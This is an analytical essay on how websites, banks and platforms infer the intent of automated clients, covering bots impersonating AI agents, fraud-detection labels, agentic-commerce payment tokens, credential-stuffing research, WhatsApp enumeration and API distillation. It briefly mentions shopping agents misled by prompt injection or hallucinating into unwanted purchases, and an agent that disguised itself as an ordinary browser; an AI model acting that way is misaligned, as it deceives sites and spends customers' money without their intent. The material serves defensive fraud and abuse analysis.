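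Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 different AI bots. The names included OpenAI's and Claude's crawlers, and the scanner looked for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*). The content of the scanner's requests is the best evidence of its purpose, because an honest crawler has no use for a site's private keys. The constant name changes are also suspicious, but a site can notice them only if it can link the requests to one another.

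### 414,210 failed visits to a sign-in page

Cequence, which sells bot management and API security, published two cases from its customers' traffic in autumn 2026. Pogorelec (2026) recounts both in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*.

In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Cequence concluded that the visitor was a credential-stuffing operation using the agent's name as cover. The fake agent made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

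Taken together, the visits are strong evidence of abuse, although a single failed login in an assistant's name could be a customer's mistyped password. If genuine visits succeeded even once in 10,000 tries, 414,210 of them would produce about 41 successes. A redesigned login page could make a real assistant fail every time, but its users would presumably also have sent it to look at products.

The complete lack of success is odd even for credential stuffing, since attackers rely on a few stolen passwords working. The list may have contained no working passwords, or the marketplace may already have been refusing these visits. We can't tell which from Pogorelec's account. If the site was refusing them, the errors are partly due to its defences, and an honest client with the same traits would have failed too. The record of usernames would help distinguish an attacker, who tries thousands of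 different accounts, from a confused assistant, which tries its owner's.

The attacker also made the pattern easier to see by using one name for all the visits. If the attacker had divided the same attempts among the names of fifty common browser versions, they would have been much harder to distinguish from those of customers who had forgotten their passwords. But a stream of visits consisting only of failed sign-in attempts would justify the same response even if it really came from the agent.

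### A real agent that looked like a desktop browser

In the other case, new automated traffic appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites in September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The client signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for trade-in and put new devices in the cart. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser throughout.

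A browser update exposed the suspicious traffic as automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, because people usually restart their browsers at different times. In the suspicious stream, the share using the new version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in roughly 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a fleet of browsers it runs in the cloud. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

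No single visit could have revealed this, because each one showed a normal browser version. The signal exists only in a group, which someone must already have separated from the carrier's other visitors by some other means. Like the failed logins, it is evidence about a group that the service then applies to each member.

The patterns in the two cases support different conclusions, and each has other possible causes:

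| Pattern | What it supports | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit goes to the sign-in page | The client wants access to accounts | A tool that checks whether the login page works |
| Every sign-in fails | The client has no working passwords | The site is refusing it, or an update broke an honest assistant |
| 98% of the traffic changes version in 48 hours | One party manages the browsers | An employer updating its staff's computers |
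| The traffic starts a day after an agent's launch | It comes from that agent | Coincidence, or an impostor using the launch as cover |
| Sign-in and the second factor succeed | The account's owner is cooperating | A thief has tricked the owner into giving up the code |
| The client reads bills and puts devices in the cart | It is doing a customer's errands | A thief is preparing to order phones on someone else's account |

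The version change indicates that the traffic was automated and suggests a common operator, but it is not evidence of intent. The judgement that the traffic was harmless rests on the last two rows, which list the signs a competent thief would try hardest to imitate. Knowing whether account owners complained would help distinguish harmless traffic from theft, but Pogorelec does not say whether any did.

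Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions on its customers' sites between July and September 2026 gave no verified identity (Lagonsin, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, 2026). If that figure is right, the lack of a verified identity is almost useless as evidence of abuse. Even if every abusive agent lacked one, its absence would multiply the odds of abuse by only 1 / 0.977, or about 1.02.

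### What agents do on real sites

Cequence also examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them, the agent was reading pages or comparing products. About one visit in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) cites a later Cequence figure of 13% for the share of visits in which agents act.

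An impostor can do the most damage in the roughly 40,000 visits that went beyond reading, so a site can save its most intrusive checks for those. Cequence similarly recommends extra verification for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

Pogorelec's article presents the 85% figure under a heading that calls most agent traffic harmless, but the figure describes only actions. A reseller's price scraper also reads pages and compares products, and so does a thief choosing what to order.

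The share of agents at sensitive pages is also changing quickly. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome saw monthly AI traffic to its customers' login pages grow more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. DataDome's overall AI agent traffic rose another 41.5% in the third quarter, when Meta's agent Muse began to reach sensitive forms, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). The rise at login pages could mean more customers asking assistants to check on their orders, more attackers, or both, so a service would have had little reason in June to trust a base rate of abuse it had learned in January.

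### Sessions that pass between a person and an agent

A site that checks visitors only when they arrive will miss whatever changes afterwards. In 2026, Cloudflare introduced Precursor, a script that it inserts into its customers' pages to assess behaviour throughout a visit. Its measurements include how the pointer accelerates, how often it corrects its course and the rhythm of its movement. Lee and Elmore report 206 million of these assessments in 24 hours, across 73,438 sites and services.

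In this traffic, suspicious behaviour often starts in the middle of a session, after a visitor has passed any initial check. Lee and Elmore don't report how often this happens, what share of sessions are partly human and partly automated, or any error rates.

Behaviour is harder to interpret in mixed sessions, where a person and an agent both act. Suppose a customer spends ten minutes looking at shoes and then asks an assistant to pay. The pointer stops moving naturally, the form fills in an instant and the order goes through. A site that labels the whole session "human" will treat the checkout as suspicious, and one that labels it "bot" may turn away a customer who had already decided to buy. The change is evidence that something else has taken control, but it doesn't show whether the customer agreed to this, because a criminal's program that has taken over a logged-in session could produce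 a similar change. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) likewise notes that fast checkouts can look the same but differ in intent.

Lee and Elmore propose resolving such cases with trust, a reputation that builds up over time, which they distinguish from the risk of a particular action. They compare it to someone ringing the doorbell frantically at night, which is alarming until the camera shows a friend from next door. This helps with returning customers and known agents, but a client new to the site has no reputation to draw on.

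Cloudflare sells Precursor's detection as part of its bot products, and its rivals describe the problem in ways that favour their own products. In a June blog post, Cequence (2026) states that AI agents "do not run browsers", so scripts like Cloudflare's collect nothing from them, and it recommends its own analysis of network behaviour. Its claim about browsers is true of agents that call an API directly, but not of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested. A site that receives both kinds of agent would need evidence from both browser scripts and network behaviour.

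### What DataDome's test of 21,491 sites measured

In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the home pages of 21,491 of the most visited websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and 2.4% stopped all ten.

DataDome sells the protection that most of these sites appear to lack, and "fail" is a strong word for the result. The company tested only home pages, so a shop that admits every visitor there but checks carefully at login would count as a failure. The test bots also did nothing abusive, so a site that judged clients by their purpose would have good reason to admit them. The test measures how many sites block harmless bots at the home page. It can't show how many sites would recognise an attack, or how many of the 2.4% also turn away customers'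 assistants.

### What counts as a bad bot

The same DataDome report covers traffic on more than 75,000 customer sites over the year to June 2026. People made 73.4% of the requests, "bad bots" 15.4%, "good bots" 9.9% and AI agents 1.25%. Bad-bot traffic grew 124% over the year and human traffic grew 13.2%.

Scraping made up 70.9% of the bad-bot traffic, so the headline total depends mainly on whether copying a site's content is bad:

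| What counts as bad | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Everything DataDome includes | 15.4% |
| The same without scraping | about 4.5% |
| Credential stuffing only | about 1.0% |

A publisher whose income depends on visitors may well regard scraping as theft, while a shop that wants its prices in comparison tools gets free advertising from some of the same requests. DataDome would count the ticket site's price scraper as a bad bot. If the scraper were an LLM agent, Cequence could count it among the 85% in its sample that were reading or comparing. The same requests can therefore put a client in either category, and neither company is necessarily wrong.

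Estimates of bot traffic also depend on where it is measured. Cloudflare put bots at 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week ending June 5, 2026, about twice DataDome's figure for all automated traffic. Rijo attributes most of the gap to method. Cloudflare counts traffic as it arrives, whereas about 60% of DataDome's customers have another company's basic filter in front of DataDome's, so many bots are never counted. DataDome's sample is also unusual, since sites that pay for bot protection may attract more attacks than others. DataDome counts attempted attacks, including those it blocks, so its totals are a poor measure of harm done.

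Nobody outside DataDome has audited these figures, and most of the vendors' evidence has the same weakness. The company that labels the traffic usually also sells the detector, and the label is often the detector's own output. At one global consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days. Pogorelec writes that about 82% of them had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The older method missed nearly 2.9 million abusive attempts if all of those were abusive, but it was right to let through any that came from customers or their assistants. Determining which detector was wrong would take evidence from outside both systems, such as a complaint from a customer who could not log in.

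## Fraud analytics and learning from losses

Banks and payment companies get evidence of this kind every day. Cardholders check their statements and report payments they didn't make, and each report gives the bank an outcome label. The bank also has the card's history, often going back several years, and can roughly estimate what each mistake costs. Missing a fraud costs about as much as the payment. Declining an honest customer can cost more than one sale, because the customer may never come back. Roberta Del Monte Radford of Airbnb made this point in a talk reported in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026).

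A website that serves pages to anonymous visitors rarely has any of this. The record of fraud teams is therefore a good guide to how well a service can judge requests when it later learns how some of them turned out.

### One card payment, from request to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a detection system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. Suppose someone buys running shoes online for €80. The payment goes through up to five stages:

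1. The card company's server checks the card's status, balance and spending limit within a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Investigators write these rules by hand. One might refuse any payment made on an unsecured website, for example.
3. If no rule applies, the payment goes through. The system then adds the cardholder's recent history, such as average spending, and scoring rules look for known warning signs. In one example, a payment scores 0.95 if the card's previous payment came from another continent less than an hour earlier.
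4. A classifier trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud from all of this information together.
5. Investigators take the most suspicious payments and phone the cardholders. Each answer becomes a label, and the investigators immediately block any card that a fraudster has used.

The last three stages happen after the bank has approved the payment, so they mainly prevent the next fraud on the same card.

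Investigators have time for only a few calls a day. For every other payment, the bank waits to see whether the cardholder disputes it. If the cardholder does, sometimes weeks later, the bank labels the payment fraudulent. If nobody complains within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts the payment as genuine. It typically retrains the classifier at the end of each day on the labels it has by then.

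Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of training the classifier on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the remaining labels arrived after a week. The table gives results for 2014 and 2015. The last column shows the chance that the classifier ranks a random fraud above a random honest payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

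| What the classifier learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Older payments with settled labels | 25 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' recent answers | 32 | 0.87 |
| Both, mixed together | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 37 | 0.94 |
| All recent payments, with every label known at once | 30 | 0.96 |

The investigators' answers are few but recent, and they have little influence when the bank mixes them with a far larger number of old payments. Training a separate classifier on them raised the number of frauds found per 100 calls from 25 to 37. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) also separates the investigators' answers from the old payments. No bank could build the classifier in the last row, because it would have to know within a day whether each payment was fraudulent.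 That classifier ranked payments best overall but was worse at choosing which cards to check.

Even with the best realistic version, investigators contacted 63 cardholders who had not been defrauded for every 37 who had. A bank can accept that ratio because a phone call is a mild response. If a shop blocked customers with the same precision, most of the customers it turned away would be honest.

The classifiers also go out of date, because customers spend differently during holidays and fraudsters change their methods. To measure this, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from two separate months into one stream with an abrupt change in the middle. After the change, card precision fell by 12.5% for the classifier that used only delayed labels and by 7.7% for the two-part version. Precision also rose and fell with the number of fraudulent cards, so a fall in precision can mean either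 that the detector has got worse or that there is less fraud to find.

Newer methods do better on public data. *AIBL* (2026) tested a method that learns what normal payments look like and flags those that don't fit. It caught 78 of 100 frauds and flagged only 2 of 4,900 normal payments, for a precision of 97.5%. But 2% of the test payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.172% in the full data set. At the true share of fraud, the same error rates would give a precision of about 77%. That estimate is uncertain because two false alarms are too few to measure the false positive rate well. The payments are a sample from the 2013 data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, so the result shows that methods have improved, but not how well banks detect fraud today.

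### Accounts that act together

A new account has no history to compare a payment with, so fraud teams at banks and platforms also look for links between accounts, such as a shared device, card or address, or actions that repeatedly happen at the same time.

Facebook deployed a system called SynchroTrap on its own site and on Instagram to detect synchronised actions. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes one attack in which 450 accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills from a few IP addresses over a week. By comparison, 450 ordinary users uploaded photos from many addresses at scattered times.

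The system treated two actions as matching if they involved the same object, such as an IP address or a followed account, and happened within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then compared accounts in pairs:

similarity = matching actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts

If two accounts each upload ten photos from one address and eight of the uploads match, there are twelve distinct actions, so the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap joined similar accounts into groups, and Facebook's security team treated groups of more than 200 as attacks.

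In August 2013, the system found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five kinds of activity the system covered. The company's other defences had caught only about 253,000 of the accounts.

Of the accounts that reviewers examined for promoting rogue apps, 29% were fake, but attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners, so many of the owners were innocent. Synchronised behaviour was good evidence that one party controlled the accounts, and the rogue apps and diet-pill photos showed what that party wanted.

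Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without being grouped. With one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 10^49 accounts, which is far too high to matter in practice. The real protection is that spreading the work out makes it less profitable, because attackers have a limited number of machines and their customers want a certain number of followers by a certain date.

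Facebook's later system, Deep Entity Classification, relied on information that is harder for an attacker to control. The owner of a fake account can keep its number of friend requests normal but can't decide how many requests all of its friends send. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) computed more than 20,000 features for each account from the people, groups, devices and addresses connected to it.

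Facebook had too few reliable labels to train a classifier on that many features, so Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on tens of millions of rough labels from user reports, simple rules and known attacks. They used it to condense each account's features into a short list of numbers, then trained a second classifier on those numbers, using about 240,000 labels from human reviewers.

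Over a month of live use, reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the accounts the system classed as abusive. Abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts in that period, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. They found no sign that attackers had adapted, although Facebook had seen attackers adapt to earlier detectors within hours. "Abusive" here means that a reviewer judged the account to have broken Facebook's rules, so even these unusually good labels don't directly record what the owner wanted.

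Facebook also developed a model that analyzes the sequence of an account's interactions. *TIES* (2020) describes its use against fake accounts and risky advertising payments.

### Following the money to where it leaves

More recent work at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, examines where the proceeds of fraud go. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) argue that fraudsters can create thousands of accounts cheaply but struggle to find thousands of places to cash out. Each complicit merchant or driver has to pass an identity check, and recruiting the hundredth costs as much as recruiting the first. Payments from many fake accounts therefore tend to go to a few recipients.

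He and Loh start from a weak warning sign, such as a phone with altered software, and calculate how concentrated it is at each recipient. If t is the recipient's number of payments, s the number with the warning sign, p the rate of the sign across the whole platform and M the average number of payments per recipient, then

adjusted share = (s + M·p) / (t + M)

score = (adjusted share − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t)

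The adjustment keeps small recipients from scoring highly by chance. Suppose 5% of all payments carry the sign and the average merchant has 200 payments. A merchant with the sign on 400 of its 1,000 payments scores about 42, while a merchant with only two payments, both with the sign, scores close to zero. In quiet periods at Grab, no recipient scored much above 30, so He and Loh recommend investigating recipients that score above 40.

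They applied the method to two real incidents. In late 2025, passengers with fake accounts used promotional codes to pay for invented trips with complicit drivers. Using a code was a poor sign of fraud by itself, because only about 16% of the people who used one on a sample day were known fraudsters. Among the users whom the method linked to drivers scoring at least 10, 91% were known fraudsters. This group included 3,322 of the 3,337 known fraudsters.

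The other incident involved stolen cards. He and Loh estimate that the method's precision was at least 87%, although only 81 of the 466 users flagged on a sample day (17%) were on the police list of fraudsters. The police had stopped updating the list partway through the incident. About 15 months later, He and Loh took a random sample of 20 of the other 385 users and found that Grab had since closed all 20 accounts, with notes consistent with payment fraud. The estimate relies on Grab's own later decisions, but it shows that an incomplete list of labels can make a detector look much less precise than it is. The method also missed many fraudsters, since only 56% of the known ones in this incident showed the warning sign at all.

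### Card testing at Stripe

Criminals who buy stolen card numbers often don't know which ones still work, so they test them with small payments. Tests at a large shop are hidden among thousands of legitimate payments, and a single test can look like any other small purchase, so the evidence is in the sequence of payments.

The payment processor Stripe trained a model on tens of billions of transactions to find such patterns. Stripe adapted the approach from language models, which learn from sequences of words. Gautam Kedia, who leads Stripe's applied machine learning, told The Stack that it wasn't obvious this would work, because payments resemble language in some ways and are extremely unlike it in others.

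Stripe reports that the model raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. Because this is a relative increase and a detection rate can't exceed 100%, the previous models must have caught at most 61% of these attacks. The detection rate doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the model blocks.

Card testing produces unusually good labels because the attacker has to submit payments and the card issuer responds to each one. A site that attackers only browse gets no comparable response. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe labels the successful tests that its defences missed, adds cases from manual reviews and new kinds of attack, and quickly retrains on the result.

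### What the labels leave out

When a bank refuses a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was honest, because the customer has no charge to dispute. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, for example, contain only payments that passed the blocking rules. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) draws on earlier work that calls this the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes make mistakes hard to correct. If a shop refuses every payment from a data centre's address, its records will never contain the honest purchases that would show that the rule is wrong.

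A service can estimate how often it refuses honest payments by letting some suspicious ones through at random. Suppose a shop refuses 1,000 payments a week and starts to accept a random 2% of them. If 15 of those 20 turn out to be honest, the shop can estimate that 75% of its refusals are mistakes, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The shop will also have accepted five frauds it would otherwise have refused, so companies are understandably reluctant to do this. He and Loh rule out letting known attacks continue to provide a comparison, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that investigators would ignore requests to check payments chosen only for the information they would provide.

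Statistical correction doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Investigators' answers cover only suspicious payments, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried the standard remedy of giving less weight to the kinds of payment most likely to be checked. These are also the most likely to be fraudulent, and the number of frauds found per 100 cards fell from 32 to 26.

The labels on accepted payments can be wrong too. A bank counts a fraudulent payment as genuine if the cardholder never notices it. An honest customer may dispute a valid payment after forgetting a subscription or failing to recognise a shop's billing name, and a dishonest one may do so to get free goods. Merchants can contest such claims. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, reports that businesses that add the evidence Stripe recommends, such as tracking numbers, win three times as often as those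 that add none. Businesses with good evidence are presumably more likely to send it, so the figure doesn't measure how much the recommendations help. It still shows that a dispute is only a claim, so a classifier trained on disputes learns to predict which customers will complain, whether or not there was fraud.

Acting on a prediction can also remove the label needed to test it. Bakouch describes a signal that alerts merchants when a payment is likely to trigger a fraud warning, so that they can refund it first. A refunded customer has little reason to complain, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

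Some abuse never produces a dispute because no cardholder loses anything. Bakouch reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network are linked to people who open several accounts, for example to reuse a free trial. The reseller who buys forty concert seats through separate accounts pays with valid cards, so a fraud model trained on disputes would classify every purchase as legitimate.

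### When an agent does the shopping

Fraud systems compare a payment with the customer's usual behaviour, but some of the data for that comparison is missing when a shopping agent makes the purchase. Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* distinguishes interaction data, such as the device and the customer's behaviour on the page, from data about the customer and the order. An agent that buys through an API supplies no interaction data, and one that controls a cloud browser supplies data about its platform instead of the customer's interaction data.

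Old rules can then produce false alarms. Suppose a customer in Lisbon pays for lunch by card and then asks an assistant hosted in Virginia to buy shoes. If the bank infers an online payment's location from its IP address, the payment matches the example of two continents in one hour and scores 0.95.

Stripe replaces the missing signals with history from its whole network. Sadanani explains in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that a buyer who is new to a shop has often paid another business through Stripe, so Stripe already knows something about the person and the card. Sadanani writes that fraud rates have been "near zero" since retailers including Coach and Ashley Furniture began selling through Stripe's tools for agents.

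There are good reasons not to rely on that figure yet. It is the company's own, and Sadanani advises retailers to begin with a small set of simple products, which may attract less fraud than a full catalogue. The service was also only months old, and disputes take weeks to arrive. The same delay affects anyone learning from agent traffic. A bank that waits a month for disputes would still have had no settled labels for any of the new agent's traffic three weeks after that agent first appeared at Cequence's telecom carrier.

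SEON's *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* argues that customer and payment data will remain more reliable than behavioral signals. An agent can imitate a person's typing, but that doesn't improve the history of the email address or card behind the order. The argument is strong for fraudsters who use new identities, but weaker for a thief who has taken over a real customer's account, because the thief also gets the account's good history. The order itself may then be the best remaining evidence, for example if it sends expensive and easily resold goods to a new address.

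Losing individual signals also makes the search for groups less reliable. Suppose 5,000 people ask the same cloud assistant to check a shop every morning for lower prices, and the assistant uses twenty IP addresses. About 250 accounts would then share each address and act in the same hour every day. A system like SynchroTrap would find these accounts almost perfectly synchronised, in groups larger than the 200 accounts that Facebook treated as an attack.

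He and Loh's score has the same weakness. One of their example warning signs is several accounts on one device, which an agent platform can produce for every customer. The merchant that scored 42 in the example could be receiving stolen money or could be a shoe shop that a popular assistant recommended that morning.

A shop that recognises the platform can correct for this by comparing the platform's customers only with one another, and by linking accounts through cards and delivery addresses instead of IP addresses. It can't simply exempt the platform, because a service can act for thousands of unrelated people who have all agreed to what it does and still abuse the site. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five such services, which inflated their paying customers' popularity on Instagram, a business worth more than $1 million a month.

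Agents also make the labels harder to interpret. Ravelin, another fraud-detection company, lists new cases such as an agent that hallucinates, an agent misled by a prompt injection, and an honest customer who unknowingly uses a bad agent. The cardholder might dispute the payment in each case. If the bank records them all as card fraud, its classifier will learn to flag customers whose agents made a mistake, such as ordering the wrong size. Signifyd adds that the misuse of shopping agents often appears as "clean, fast and successful transactions", which is also how honest purchases by agents appear.

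### Proof that the customer agreed

Payment companies have responded by including evidence of the customer's permission with the purchase. Stripe and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for purchases by agents, in September 2025. In Stripe's version, the buyer allows an agent to pay with a saved card, and the agent receives a Shared Payment Token that works only for limited purposes and doesn't reveal the card number. Krauss writes that the token can also carry Stripe's risk estimates, including the likelihood that the card is stolen or that the buyer will dispute the payment.

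A token helps because a thief who has only a card number can't easily get one. Suppose one agent purchase in 500 is fraudulent, and 95% of honest purchases carry a valid token but only 5% of fraudulent ones do, mostly from hijacked accounts. The chance of fraud is then about 1 in 9,500 for a purchase with a token and 1 in 27 for one without. Pointer movement and request timing are unlikely to separate customers' agents from thieves' agents this well, since both may run the same software. But as with verified identities, a missing token is this informative only once most honest agents use tokens.

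Permission to pay also doesn't establish good intent. SEON describes both this protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as closer to a layer of trust and permission than to fraud detection. A token can't prove that the buyer understood the purchase and wasn't tricked into approving it, or that the agent chose what the buyer wanted.

The ticket reseller would have a valid token for every purchase. If the ten accounts used the same card, the payment company could link them even where the ticket site could not, but a reseller with ten cards would avoid that link. Stripe now also scores payments made through its checkout page for the likelihood that they came from a malicious bot, and Bakouch names buying up scarce stock as one use the score should catch. Cardholders won't dispute those purchases, so the labels for such a score have to come from another source, such as a site's own record of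 who broke its purchase limits.

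## Studies of API abuse

A ticket reseller can abuse a site's API without breaking into anything, because every call is valid, comes from a registered account and ends in a payment. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, gave this kind of abuse its own entry in its 2023 list for APIs, *API6:2023* (2023), and called it "unrestricted access to sensitive business flows". A business flow is a series of calls that completes something of value, such as a purchase. The entry's examples are a buyer who takes all of a scarce product to resell it, a program that fills a site with spam comments, and a client that books all the available reservations.

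Most of the other entries on the list describe technical faults, such as a server that accepts a request without checking who sent it. Business-flow abuse needs no such fault. It "operates within permitted boundaries", according to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows?*, so a filter that checks each call for signs of an attack will find nothing wrong. A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* notes that the same behaviour can be acceptable in one industry and a serious risk in another. For example, a wholesaler would welcome an order for forty of the same item, but a concert promoter would not want one client to buy forty tickets.

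The evidence of a client's purpose is in its pattern of calls. Some patterns show that purpose much more clearly than others, and trying stolen passwords is among the clearest.

### Password attacks on two universities

*Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 34 million login requests to two large universities, recorded over seven months at one and three months at the other. The universities' security staff also had more than 2,000 reports of compromised accounts, but none identified the login responsible.

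The researchers first tried to train a classifier on these reports. They grouped the requests into login sets, each containing everything one IP address sent in one day. They labelled a set malicious if its address had contacted any account that was later reported as compromised. The best classifier found 79% of the malicious sets, but its precision was only 13%. The two figures can't both be right for a test set that is half malicious, as the paper describes it, so the precision may refer to a different mix. Islam and colleagues mainly blame the labels, because the rule would, for example, label a compromised account's real owner as an attacker.

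Their final method, Araña, doesn't need labels. It has three steps:

1. **Filter.** Araña keeps the login sets in which most attempts failed. At the first university, this meant at least ten requests and a failure rate above 77%. It then removes sets that have a likely innocent explanation.
2. **Cluster.** It groups the remaining sets by their similarity on 16 features. These include the network, the browser name, the number of usernames tried, the time between requests, and the share of passwords that are weak or appear in known data breaches.
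3. **Analyse.** A person examines the most conspicuous groups.

This process turned up 29 groups that the researchers judged to be attacks, with successful logins to 1,157 accounts. Three of the groups show how much the attackers' methods varied:

| Attack | Addresses | Requests | Usernames | Passwords per username | Accounts entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords, tried slowly on 15 days | 1 | 13,289 | 8,192 | 1.02 | 501 |
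| Stolen passwords, spread over many addresses | 843 | 10,535 | 7,771 | 1.01 | 258 |
| Common passwords, aimed at a few people | 73 | 1,878 | 75 | 25 | 1 |

The second attack sent only about twelve requests from each address, so a limit on failed logins per address would barely have affected it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* tested 18,000 sites and found that only about 25% to 30% had any limit on the rate of login attempts.

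The passwords were among the best evidence of purpose. In the first two attacks, 61% and 66% of them appeared in known breaches. A client has hardly any innocent reason to try one leaked password on each of several thousand accounts, unless perhaps it belongs to a security team testing its own organisation, which would know about the test. Most services, for good reason, record nothing about the passwords people submit. But the universities' system calculated statistics about each password and erased the password itself within 24 hours.

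Araña has no measured false positive rate, because nobody had an independent record of which logins were attacks. At the second university, security staff confirmed that 373 of the 1,116 accounts were compromised. They lacked adequate logs to verify the rest, but thought 450 of those were probably compromised too. The filter also misses attackers whose passwords work too often. It excluded 16,035 requests from an attack the researchers already knew about because only 67% of them had failed.

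A website could judge logins better with information from other sites. *Detecting stuffing of a user's credentials at her own accounts* (2019) proposes that websites cooperate to spot attacks on the same person's accounts. A site would treat a login as abuse, even with the correct password, if there were enough signs of an attack elsewhere. The proposal aims to catch attempts that succeed, whereas the marketplace attack was obvious because every sign-in failed.

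### Listing WhatsApp's users

Enumeration means querying a service about one possible value after another and compiling the answers into a list. WhatsApp has to answer such queries because it shows new users which of their contacts already have the app. The phone uploads numbers from its address book, and the server returns the ones that have accounts.

In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how many accounts a client could find by looking up phone numbers. They generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and queried WhatsApp's servers through an open-source client, with up to 50,000 numbers in each request. They could check about 7,000 numbers per second in each of five sessions, so the whole list would take about three weeks. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they found 3.5 billion accounts. They also collected the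 profile pictures and personal descriptions that users had left public.

The researchers did not try to hide. They used five accounts and one university server, and they provided an email address for complaints about the server's traffic. WhatsApp never blocked the server. It temporarily banned one account, which the researchers attribute to their own mistake.

WhatsApp had no effective rate limits on these lookups to stop the study. The researchers had warned WhatsApp's owner, Meta, about this in September 2024, before they began. They reported the enumeration itself in spring 2025. Meta started working with them only at the end of August 2025, a few days before they planned to publish.

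A simple cap on lookups would have caused trouble for ordinary users, whose phones repeatedly look up the same people. A phone that checks 300 contacts once a day makes 109,500 lookups a year, all for the same 300 people, while a scraper could use that many lookups to learn about 109,500 people. WhatsApp therefore now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of the user's account, and limits that number. It also feeds the estimate into machine-learning models that detect scrapers. Gegenhuber and colleagues helped test the new measures and confirmed that they were working by early October.

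The new limit makes enumeration harder but not impossible. If each account could be used to check 10,000 different numbers (an invented figure), checking all 63 billion would take 6.3 million accounts.

Only about one in eighteen of the generated numbers belonged to a WhatsApp user. A real address book would presumably produce far more matches, so a high share of misses is also a useful sign that the numbers were generated, much as frequent failed connections are a sign of port scanning.

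All this shows that the client wanted a list of WhatsApp's users, but not why. These researchers wanted to measure a weakness, and they deleted the data before publishing. A spammer could have sent the same requests, as could a government looking for users in a country that bans the app. The university address was some evidence of good intent, though a criminal could have used a hacked university computer. WhatsApp didn't need to know the purpose to justify a limit, since such a list is dangerous if it leaks, whoever compiled it.

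### Copying a language model through its API

Purpose is harder to judge when the service is a language model. Many honest customers send it huge numbers of similar requests, and any harm depends on what the sender does with the answers. In distillation, for example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. AI companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but some forbid customers from doing it to build a competitor.

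In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a typical account's volume would not have stood out.

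Individual prompts didn't stand out either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Some of Anthropic's evidence came from the requests, and some came from elsewhere:

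| Evidence | Where it came from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
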